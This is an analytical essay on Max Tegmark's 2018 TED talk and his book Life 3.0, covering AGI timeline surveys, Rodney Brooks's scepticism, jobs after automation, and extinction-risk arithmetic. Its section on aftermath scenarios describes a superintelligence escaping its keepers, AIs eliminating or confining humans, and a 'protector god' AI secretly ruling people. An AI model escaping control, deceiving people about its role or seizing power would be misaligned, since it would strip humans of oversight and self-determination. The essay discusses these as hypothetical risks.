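# Max Tegmark's 2018 TED talk "How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI"

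## What Tegmark argued at TED in 2018

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent most of his career on cosmology before turning to machine learning and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2010s. He co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In August 2017 he published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about what might happen once machines become as capable as people. In April 2018 he condensed the book's main argument into a talk of about seventeen minutes, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*.

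Tegmark gave the talk at the annual conference of TED, a New York nonprofit that films short talks for a general audience and puts them online for free. TED (2018) announced 1,500 attendees from 57 countries and more than 100 speakers and performers, over five days in Vancouver, under the theme "The Age of Amazement". The organisers wanted to include some dread, and TED's head, Chris Anderson, told the news agency AFP in *'Ideas' conference to grapple with dark side of tech* (2018) that "there is good amazing and there is amazing terrifying".

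### From bacteria to friendly machines

According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, Tegmark opened by saying that after 13.8 billion years the universe has produced creatures who can look out at it through telescopes, and that what they see is almost entirely dead. He said technology could help life flourish for billions of years and through much of the cosmos. He then sorted life into three stages. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, cannot learn anything during its lifetime. Life 2.0 is humanity, which can learn, and he compared learning a language or a job skill to installing new software in the brain. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could also redesign its hardware, though he allowed that pacemakers and cochlear implants may already have brought people to "life 2.1". A machine counts as a stage of life only under a loose definition, such as the one in his book *Life 3.0*, which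 the reading notes on sive.rs give as a "process that can retain its complexity and replicate".

Tegmark then turned to Apollo 11 as an example of people using a powerful technology wisely. He used it to introduce the metaphor that organises the rest of the talk. He credited the metaphor to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early FLI board member. A successful space mission needs a powerful engine, a crew that can steer the rocket and a decision about where it should go. Tegmark asked about the power, steering and destination of AI.

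Separating AI's power, steering and destination is useful because people who argue about AI often confuse the three. How capable machines will become is a matter of prediction, whether anyone can direct them is a matter of engineering and politics, and where to go with them is a matter of values. Someone can be right about one and badly wrong about another. But the rocket metaphor also assumes one agency in charge and one agreed destination, as Apollo 11 had with NASA and the Moon. Several companies and governments were developing AI in 2018 with no common authority directing them, which Tegmark passes over when he says "we".

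In the part of the talk on power, Tegmark defined intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He wanted a definition broad enough for both brains and computers, and he rejected the idea that only things made of meat can be smart, calling it "carbon-chauvinism". His definition doesn't require consciousness or worthwhile goals, so a machine could be extremely intelligent in his sense while pursuing something that no person would want. His later case for danger depends on this possibility.

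Tegmark listed recent feats, such as robots doing backflips, rockets flying themselves and software generating fake faces. He talked longest about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became the best Go player in the world by playing only against itself. He was most impressed that, in both chess and Go, it outdid the researchers who had spent decades handcrafting game-playing software.

Tegmark pictured AI's abilities as a sea rising over a landscape of tasks. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which the water covers everything and AI matches human intelligence at all tasks. By this definition, anyone who says that people will always do some jobs better than machines is saying that AGI will never arrive. If it does arrive, AI would take over most of the work of improving AI. Progress might then become very fast, an "intelligence explosion" that ends in superintelligence,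 meaning AI vastly smarter than people in every respect. He called this possibility controversial. He contrasted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected AGI to take hundreds of years, with DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who was working to bring it about much sooner. He said that in recent surveys, most AI researchers agreed with Hassabis.

In the part on steering, Tegmark argued mainly for thinking ahead. He said people had learned to manage fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, the seat belt and the airbag. He called this a "lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons or AGI, where the first serious mistake might leave no chance to learn from it. Some people had told him that such talk was Luddite scaremongering. He replied that MIT calls it safety engineering, and that NASA did the same when it worked through everything that could go wrong before Apollo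 11. He described a "wisdom race" between the power of technology and people's ability to manage it, and recommended three of the 23 principles from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California: avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, reduce the inequality that AI brings, and spend much more on safety research.

Tegmark then argued that the danger peculiar to AGI is competence rather than malice. People drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and wanted other things, not because they hated them. To avoid the same fate, he said, people need to work out how to make machines understand, adopt and retain human goals, a problem usually called value alignment.

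Tegmark then asked whose goals AI should serve. He called this question of destination "the elephant in the room that almost nobody talks about", even at TED, which was about right for that week. Axios' *Our AI future dominates the conversation at TED2018* (2018) describes AI that reads hidden emotions and fabricates videos of people speaking. In *From AI-Composed Music to a New York-to-Shanghai SpaceX Rocket*, Imber recalled an orchestral piece composed by a computer and a proposal for software that votes on its owner's behalf. Still, Axios noted that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was due to speak that Friday on whether AI would bring about the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence outpaces human intelligence.

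Tegmark went quickly through some possible futures. He objected to a superintelligence that people keep enslaved, to a world that machines inherit after human extinction, and to a retreat to low technology. He preferred what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "friendly AI", a superintelligence that treats people well because its values match theirs. He ended by saying that people can either be complacent, trust that every new technology will turn out well and "drift like a rudderless ship towards our own obsolescence", or be ambitious and think hard about how to steer and where to go. The talk's title comes from his last sentence, in which he hoped that technology would leave people "not overpowered but empowered".

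### The argument in steps

Tegmark did not lay out his case as premises and a conclusion, but it goes into that form without much forcing:

1. AGI is likely to arrive within decades.
2. If people drift into it unprepared, that could be the biggest mistake in human history.
3. A very good outcome is also possible.
4. What people do beforehand affects which outcome they get.
5. So people should choose a destination and plan how to reach it.

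Tegmark supports the first premise indirectly. The surveys are evidence of what researchers believed, and he gave neither the figures nor the wording of the questions. The backflips and the Go victories are evidence that AI was improving quickly, but not of how much was left to do. To his credit, he named a prominent dissenter, Brooks. If Brooks had been right, the argument would have been less urgent but not much weaker, since a catastrophe two centuries away is still worth some planning.

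Tegmark stated the second premise more strongly than it is worded above. He told the audience that bumbling into AGI unprepared "will probably be the biggest mistake in human history". He was more careful about the particular disasters, saying it "could" enable a brutal global dictatorship and "maybe even human extinction". He supports the premise with the rhino example, which illustrates well that a cleverer species can destroy another without any ill will. The example is a weaker guide to whether AGI would have goals far from human ones, because people will design and train AGI, while rhinos had no hand in designing people. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how much that difference matters.

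Tegmark also uses the term AGI inconsistently. Early in the talk, it means AI that *matches* human intelligence at all tasks, but when he discusses the rhino, AGI is "by definition smarter than us". The two definitions might be reconciled, since a machine that equalled the best human at every task would outdo any one person overall. An intelligence explosion could also take AI from human level to beyond it, but Tegmark had presented that only as a possibility. Either way, a survey in which researchers expect AGI within decades does not show that they expect superintelligence within decades, and both the worst and the best futures in the talk depend heavily on superintelligence.

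Tegmark mostly asserted the third premise. He said of friendly AI that "if we can do this, it could be awesome", a claim that depends heavily on the "if". It also assumes that human intelligence is what holds people back, and that without this limit only the laws of physics would constrain them. This is quite plausible for disease but less so for poverty and crime, where the problem is often who gets what. Tegmark partly conceded this a few minutes earlier, when he said "shame on us" if AI makes the economy much bigger and people still cannot divide the gains so that everyone is better off.

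He supports the fourth premise with precedents. Biologists and chemists pushed successfully for bans on biological and chemical weapons, and NASA's foresight got three men to the Moon and back. Both precedents lend the premise some support, but Apollo did not get everything right the first time. A fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule afterwards. The programme could learn from the fire because the harm was limited to one crew, whereas Tegmark worries that we may not get a second attempt with AGI.

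Tegmark's conclusion follows easily, perhaps too easily, because planning takes little effort compared with what is at stake. It holds as long as AGI is not a remote fantasy and planning helps a little. Hardly anyone would defend the opposing view as Tegmark voiced it, which was to build machines that make all humans obsolete and ask "what could possibly go wrong?" Some of his serious opponents think AGI is too distant for useful planning, and others think nobody should build it. Tegmark did reject low technology as "suicide from a cosmic perspective", arguing that an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. That is a reason not to freeze technology at its present level, but people might still be able to develop much more technology without building AGI, an option he did not discuss.

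In its description of the talk, TED promises "the concrete steps we should take today". Tegmark spent a little over four and a half minutes on steering and less than three and a half on the destination, but he used the steering time to explain why people should prepare. The concrete steps he gave came from Asilomar and are jobs for governments and funders. Two of them, on weapons and on inequality, would be worth doing even if AGI never came. For the hard technical part, he named three tasks (understand, adopt, retain) but no method for any of them. A listener would have come away with a fairly good idea of what to want, but knowing only that somebody ought to work on how to get it. That is forgivable in a short talk for lay people, at a time when nobody had a proven way to align a superintelligence. Still, the talk is better as a case for caring about the problem than as a plan.

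### The audience, and the book's larger one

Kumar (2018) reported in *FLI April, 2018 Newsletter* that Tegmark had just given the talk, and Kumar (2018) reported in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* that TED had released the video. By mid-June 2026 the talk had 1,663,696 plays on TED's own site. That is respectable but not exceptional for an organisation that, as TED reported in 2018, was already drawing over 3.2 billion views a year across all its channels.

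The talk drew few direct responses, and those have little substance. Jane Wakefield interviewed Tegmark at the conference for BBC World Service's *TED 2018* (2018). According to MIT News, he told her that AI is neither evil nor good but "a tool that can amplify our ability to do whatever we want". This is slightly at odds with the talk, in which he worries about a machine that pursues its own goals.

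Some summaries of the talk misreported it. Hoare (2018), in *TED Talk*, a tabloid-style story from the week of the release, turned it into a warning that robots would enslave people. Tegmark had spoken of people enslaving a superintelligence, "like an enslaved god", which Hoare printed as "an enslaved dog". Hoare also left out friendly AI, the future Tegmark recommended. The Michael Dukakis Institute, where Tegmark sat on a committee, misread the talk less severely. Its summary, *How to be empowered by AI?*, ends with the hope that people will steer AI carefully "and keep it under control", but Tegmark had argued against trying to keep a superintelligence under control. There are also brief notices, such as Trend Hunter's *Max Tegmark's Talk on Artificial Intelligence Considers Its Benefits* (2018) and a listing in the online course catalogue Class Central, none of which disputes the talk's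 premises.

The real criticism is in the reviews of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which reached more influential readers. It spent two weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list for hardcover non-fiction, and Barack Obama put it among his favourite books of 2018. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who shares many of Tegmark's concerns, wrote in *Nature* that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly with the premise". Other reviewers were more critical. The *Kirkus* reviewer found Tegmark's solutions to mass unemployment "a stretch". The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer complained that Tegmark called for research on how to control superintelligent machines while admitting that controlling them would be almost impossible. Frank Rose, in the *Wall Street Journal*, thought the book lucid but found its invitation to readers to discuss which future they want "noble but naive". He also warned that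 many computer scientists still fiercely opposed the idea that a superintelligence could run amok.

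## Will machines match people at every task?

Tegmark supports his first premise, that AGI is likely to arrive within decades, with a map and some surveys. The map shows every task that people can do. Elevation represents how hard a task is for AI to do as well as a person, and sea level represents what AI can do today. As AI improves, the sea rises and covers more tasks. Tegmark advised his audience to avoid careers at the waterfront.

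AGI means matching people at all tasks, so it corresponds to a complete flood. If people still outperform machines at even one task, including a humble one such as unblocking drains, AGI has not arrived, however capable machines are at everything else.

An intelligence explosion could start before machines match people at every task. The water only has to cover one place on the map, the design of AI itself. Tegmark explains this in a passage of *Life 3.0* that Thompson (2023) reprints in *AI: The Great Flood*. Until machines can design AI, people raise the water by improving machines. After that, machines can improve machines, and the water might rise much faster, "rapidly submerging all land". In the talk he simplified the order, so that AGI comes first and AI then takes over the research. The book's version is more careful, because a machine could design a better machine without being able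 to fold shirts.

### Moravec's flood

Tegmark took the image from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and credited him in the book. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers had begun to flood the lowlands half a century earlier, when they replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 they had reached the foothills, and IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten the world chess champion. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048, and proposed that people build arks.

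Moravec based the date on computing power. The human retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. Matching the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times larger, should therefore take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. The estimate is rough, and it leaves open whether anyone will know what software to run on those computers.

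Moravec also thought the land is higher in some places because people are strong at whatever long mattered for survival and weak at everything else, while a computer's potential is the same across all tasks. On this theory, walking across a cluttered room feels easier than long division only because people evolved over a very long time to walk, and never evolved to divide.

Tegmark changed what height represents when he redrew the map for *Life 3.0*. In his caption, it represents "difficulty for computers". Moravec's version is more useful in one way, because its heights come from a claim about people. Anyone can work them out before a machine has tried the task, and events can prove them wrong. Tegmark's heights depend on what is hard for computers, which people mostly discover by watching computers try.

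### What "within decades" rested on

Tegmark did not name the surveys he had in mind. The most likely is one that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran in May and June 2016, with some funding from FLI, and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

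"Most AI researchers expect AGI within decades" is a fair paraphrase of that result, if a 50% chance counts as expecting it. But Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the answer was 122 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. North American respondents put full automation about 169 years away, around 2185, which is fairly close to what Rodney Brooks was saying. Tegmark contrasted Brooks's view with the surveys, but he could have used this survey to support either side.

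The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations remained in October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the same questions to 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecast date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, and Grace and colleagues could not explain why the dates differ so much. The form of the question also made a large difference. Researchers who gave the year by which machines had a 50% chance of matching people at all tasks put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

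The forecast date for machines matching people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over about a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasters seem to have been reacting to the news more than refining a model.

A more recent forecast uses an easier test, which leaves out physical work and therefore two of Moravec's three peaks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered questions in April and May 2026 about an AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050. Accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't would make the date somewhat later.

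None of these dates is very reliable on its own, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who had expected slightly too much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

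### The case for centuries

Brooks, the sceptic Tegmark named, is a roboticist who taught at MIT. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he recalls being one of 18 people whom the writer Martin Ford asked when AGI would arrive. The average answer was 2099. Brooks said 2200, then wished he had said 2300 and began using that year in his talks.

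In that post, he argues that anything with human-level abilities must be able to drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who used to run Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread onto the roads. By this argument, AGI must be further off than that, and probably much further, since driving is a small part of what people can do.

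The logic is sound for Tegmark's definition of AGI, which includes driving. The weak point is Urmson's figure, which was about how long driverless cars would take to spread. A car might drive as well as a person decades before most cars can. When a reader objected that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, Brooks replied that these would be confined to limited areas. That is true, but Urmson was still forecasting adoption rather than ability.

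In an interview quoted on the blog *best thing i read this week* (2025), Brooks compared today's AI researchers to Newton, who failed at alchemy because turning one element into another is a nuclear process and nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei. AGI "could be 300 years away", he said, if researchers are working with "the wrong kind of stuff". If so, steady progress is no evidence that AGI is close, because a trend line does not show whether a concept is missing. The argument is hard to refute but equally hard to use for predicting a date, since a missing idea might take three centuries to find or turn up next spring.

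Some of Moravec's colleagues had already found "a few centuries" more believable than his estimate of fifty years. He replied that AI programs had run on roughly the computing power of an insect from 1960 to 1990, so their slow progress was a poor guide to what would follow. Events since then have supported his reply more than his colleagues' view.

Still, Brooks's views deserve attention because he checks his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that he had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. He describes how driverless taxis from Google's sister company Waymo blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, while they waited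 for a remote worker to tell them how to treat a dead traffic light. In a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts 19 predictions still open. He did not expect a robot that can get around almost any American home to be on sale before 2030, or one that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

Many of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than" a given date, so they come true if the event doesn't happen before then. Making them still took some nerve in 2018, when others were promising driverless cars within a year or two. He also predicted that something big would succeed deep learning in 2023 or later, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But none of his dated predictions about AI concerns mathematics or programming, so his record is good evidence about robots but fairly weak evidence about everything else.

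### The map in 2026

Forecasts about mathematics show that people can badly misjudge how hard a task is for machines. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within six years, but to need 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely prove publishable theorems. According to Todd, the median researcher in another survey, in December 2024, thought AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

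By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but he still greatly underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult problems with known answers, and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. He had also thought there might be a wide gap between answering such problems and having new ideas, but AI crossed it within months. The 2016 definition also required a machine to think up the theorems itself, and solving problems that people have already posed does not show that it can.

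Grace and colleagues found that in October 2023, a year after machines were forecast to manage laundry, researchers still expected this to lie in the future. Moravec had the order of theorem proving and laundry right in 1998, when he put theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on a peak. The specialists predicted the opposite order in 2016.

Machines are nevertheless getting better at some of the tasks that are hardest to automate. Driving takes considerable hand-eye coordination, and Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025. In his mid-2026 post, Brooks expected it to reach ten that year, though he pointed out that remote staff still step in when a car cannot handle a situation. He also predicts that robot hands in everyday use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but allows that their dexterity may improve markedly before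 then.

Social interaction, which Moravec put as high as walking, is hard to place because it includes so many different tasks. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to handle telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more, in about eight years, which would put at least that part of social interaction far below mathematics.

AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd, and by October 2026 it had still had no large effect on GDP or employment. This is probably partly because firms take up new tools slowly, so these figures are a poor measure of what AI can do. Still, so small an effect on ordinary work is surprising in a year when AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems.

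AlphaZero, the program that impressed Tegmark, does not fit a map with a single water level. It plays chess better than any person but cannot do long division, which is well below chess on Moravec's map. A single water level implies that a system that can do one task can also do every task on lower ground. Tegmark could reply that the water level represents the best that any AI system can do at each task. But then a task's height only means how late AI masters it, so the map would fit any order of progress and could not be used to predict one.

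Uneven progress across tasks doesn't change the definition of AGI, which still requires machines to match people at all of them. But it does make the speed of progress on the tasks people are watching a poor guide to how close AGI is. In 2018 Tegmark pointed to Go and to robots doing backflips. Mathematics is a more impressive example, but progress there is weak evidence of how long it will take machines to match people at the last remaining tasks.

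### When AI does the research

AI development, the task that matters for an intelligence explosion, need not be among the last that machines master. Researchers are as divided about the explosion as Tegmark suggested. In 2016 the median survey respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of first matching them. In 2023 Grace and colleagues again found a median of 10% for two years, and 60% for thirty years. They also asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was about an even chance.

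Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will work out the missing steps themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

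He is right that assigning a gap in the plan to a future machine doesn't close it. But the age of the idea is little evidence for or against it, and AI's progress can now be measured. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The median expert on the institute's panel had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

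Newport could accept METR's figures and still doubt that the process leads to superintelligence, because a doubling is much less than an explosion and programming is only part of AI research. But the figures suggest that the change may be more gradual than the tipping point Tegmark describes. In his book, people drive progress until AI reaches a critical level of ability, and machines can drive it afterwards. If AI can take on steadily longer pieces of programming, machines could take over more and more of the research while people still do much of it.

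### Would there still be jobs?

Tegmark says that if people will always do some jobs better than machines, we will never have AGI. Taken literally, this is correct, because AGI means that there are no such jobs.

Most people who say there will always be jobs probably mean only that someone will always pay people to work, which is compatible with AGI. Some work is valuable because a person does it. Grace and colleagues gave jury service as an example when they told respondents to their 2023 survey to ignore these cases. Tegmark allowed for such jobs when he said people "might still choose to have some human jobs".

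Economists would add comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each does the work that requires giving up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 10 reports or clean 5 rooms, and a person can write 1 report or clean 2 rooms. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person spends an hour cleaning instead of writing, they write 1 fewer report and clean 2 more rooms. The AI can then clean 2 fewer rooms and use the 24 minutes saved to write 4 more reports. The same number of rooms get cleaned, and there are 3 more reports.

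So the person still has useful work to do, even though the AI is better at everything, but that work pays little. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, the AI cleans a room for 20 cents, so a person who cleans two rooms an hour can earn at most 40 cents an hour. Writing reports would pay only 10 cents.

That ceiling is always two fifths of the price of an AI hour, so for the person to earn $10 an hour, the AI would have to cost $25. Human wages would therefore depend on AI staying scarce, perhaps because chips or electricity run short. If companies can run unlimited copies for very little, wages fall with the price of a copy. Cheap AI would also make many goods cheap, so 40 cents might buy more than it does now, but it still wouldn't cover much rent, because AI can't create more land in the middle of a city.

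This somewhat supports the *Kirkus* reviewer's complaint that the solutions to mass unemployment in *Life 3.0* are a stretch. Advice to stay away from the waterfront is useful only while there are still jobs that machines can't do. People may well choose to keep some human jobs after that, but someone would have to pay for them, and at 40 cents an hour most workers could not live on wages alone.

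## Which future to aim for

Even if somebody found a way to pay people after AGI, that would leave open what kind of society they would live in. Chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* describes twelve possibilities, which Tegmark calls aftermath scenarios. Some of them include cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, and uploads, which are human minds running on computers. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the twelve for FLI along these lines:

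| Scenario | Is there a superintelligence? | Who is in charge? | What happens to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | They live alongside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | They live under strict rules, which most of them welcome |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | No single ruler | They own nothing privately and have a guaranteed income |
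| Gatekeeper | Yes, one that blocks all others | People, except where the AI has to step in | They have fairly clever robot helpers, but technology stops advancing |
| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in secret | They are happy and feel in control, and many doubt that the AI exists |
| Enslaved god | Yes | The people who confine it | They get vast wealth and technology, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | Yes | The AI | The AI gets rid of them |
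| Descendants | Yes | The AIs | They die out gracefully, as proud of the AIs as of clever children |
| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | A few survive and feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | They live under surveillance, and the state bans some AI research |
| Reversion | No | People | They return to a life like that of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | They wipe themselves out by other means, such as nuclear war |

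Conn does not specify whether the egalitarian utopia has a superintelligence. In the book, nobody in that utopia has an incentive to build one, according to a passage from the chapter posted on the website Innovation Vista.

### Choosing by elimination

Tegmark had time for only a few of these futures at TED, and he argued for friendly AI by ruling out the enslaved god, AI descendants and low technology. An argument by elimination depends on which options it considers, and his list was short. It omitted the egalitarian utopia, which has cyborgs and uploads and so is not low-tech, and the gatekeeper, a superintelligence built to stop anyone from making another.

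The egalitarian utopia lasts only until someone is curious or greedy enough to build a superintelligence, and the gatekeeper holds back technology forever. Still, a listener could reasonably prefer either to friendly AI, but would not learn from the talk that they are options.

Some of Tegmark's colleagues favour an "enslaved god", a superintelligence kept disconnected from the internet and made to invent things for whoever controls it. Tegmark quoted the Victorian historian Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and doubted that people are wise enough to handle so much power. He added that the machine might outsmart its keepers and escape, and that enslaving a superior mind might be morally wrong. There is therefore a risk whether or not the keepers stay in control, since power could corrupt them if they do and the machine could escape if they don't.

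But Acton's warning that power corrupts also applies to friendly AI. Whoever decides which values the machine will have would hold more lasting power than any dictator in history. If the keepers of an enslaved god choose badly, their successors can give it different orders, but a friendly AI that retains its goals, as Tegmark wants, may be much harder to correct. The best argument for friendly AI here is that its designers face the temptation before the machine has made anyone all-powerful, when other people can still stop them, while an enslaved god's keepers face it every day.

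Both the wrongness of enslaving machines and the appeal of AI descendants depend largely on whether the machines are conscious. It would be better if enslaved machines were not conscious, but AI descendants would need to be, or there would be nobody to enjoy the universe's future. In Amara's transcript, Tegmark asks how anyone would know that the AIs "aren't just unconscious zombies" who have tricked people into seeing them as human. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, which is a good reason not to commit entirely to either future.

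Tegmark also asked whether people who don't want humanity to go extinct should have a say. This is a better objection to AI descendants, because it would hold even if the AIs were conscious and admirable. It also applies to attempts to build friendly AI, though Tegmark didn't take it that far. Such an attempt might fail and kill everyone, so people who don't want to run that risk should have a say in whether anybody tries.

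### What friendly AI would be like

Tegmark said that friendly AI would let people choose what kind of society to live in. They could live by strict moral rules or in "an hedonistic free-for-all", among real forests or in virtual ones.

The closest scenario in the book is the benevolent dictator, in which the AI divides the world into sectors, including a pious one, a hedonistic one and a wildlife one, and people live in whichever they like. Tegmark is more open about the drawbacks in the book than in the talk. The AI enforces its rules everywhere, and some inhabitants wish that people had more freedom to shape their own society. Others are outraged by what happens in other sectors. At TED, Tegmark left out the word "dictator" and told the audience that friendly AI would make people "the masters of our own destiny". That phrase fits this scenario poorly, because people, however comfortable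 they are, only choose among societies that an AI has built and polices.

In the passage on Innovation Vista, Tegmark counts four of the twelve scenarios as friendly AI: the libertarian utopia, the protector god, the benevolent dictator and, surprisingly, the zookeeper. "Friendly" seems to mean only that the AI wants to coexist peacefully with people. In the talk, Tegmark set a higher standard, that the AI should share our values. A zookeeper AI whose captive humans lament their fate would presumably fail it. But even that standard leaves a lot undecided, such as whether the AI should rule openly or in secret, and whether it may overrule people for their own good.

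Letting people choose where to live settles some disagreements, such as the one between people who want beaches and people who want simulations. It doesn't settle whether there should be a superintelligence at all, since everyone has to live with the same answer. It also works less well for communities than for individuals. A society with strict moral rules changes once anyone can leave, and if people can't leave, the children born there never chose it. Friendly AI may still be the best of the futures Tegmark discussed, if anyone can build it, but people would still have to argue about how to live.

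### What waiting would cost

The strength of Tegmark's argument that low technology is cosmic suicide depends on how soon a natural disaster would wipe out humanity. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives an upper limit on the rate of natural extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years.

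If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so the real risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and the same calculation for the whole genus gives 1 in 870,000. The formula also gives the chance of extinction over longer periods:

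| Natural risk per year | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 51% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 68% |

Over a million years, then, Tegmark may well be right. But waiting a century before building AGI would add at most about 0.7% to the risk of natural extinction, and probably less than 0.1%. If the extra century of safety research cut the risk of extinction from AI by even one percentage point, the delay would lower the total risk of extinction. Tegmark thought that extinction was a real possibility if people bumbled into AGI, so he should have found that delay attractive. His argument counts against giving up advanced technology for ever, but hardly against delaying AGI.

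Humanity's survival may not show that the world is safe, because people could just be the lucky survivors of a dangerous one, and nobody would be around to do the calculation if they had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that a species must first develop the ability to study its own past. If natural risks were high, the few species that succeeded would mostly have done so quickly, before something killed them, and would see a short history behind them, whereas humans see a long one. In the simplest model, correcting for this bias less than doubles the limits on the risk, however rarely such an ability arises. The bias becomes severe only if the ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

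As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a natural disaster would also have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments in which people live, to cause human extinction. Some protection is possible without AGI. In 2022, NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Delay has other drawbacks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that humanity's long survival doesn't show that it is safe from dangers its ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological war. A friendly superintelligence might protect people from these dangers. The longer it takes to build one, the longer people will remain exposed to them and go on dying of diseases it could have cured. These are better reasons to hurry than asteroids are, though both assume that the superintelligence turns out friendly.

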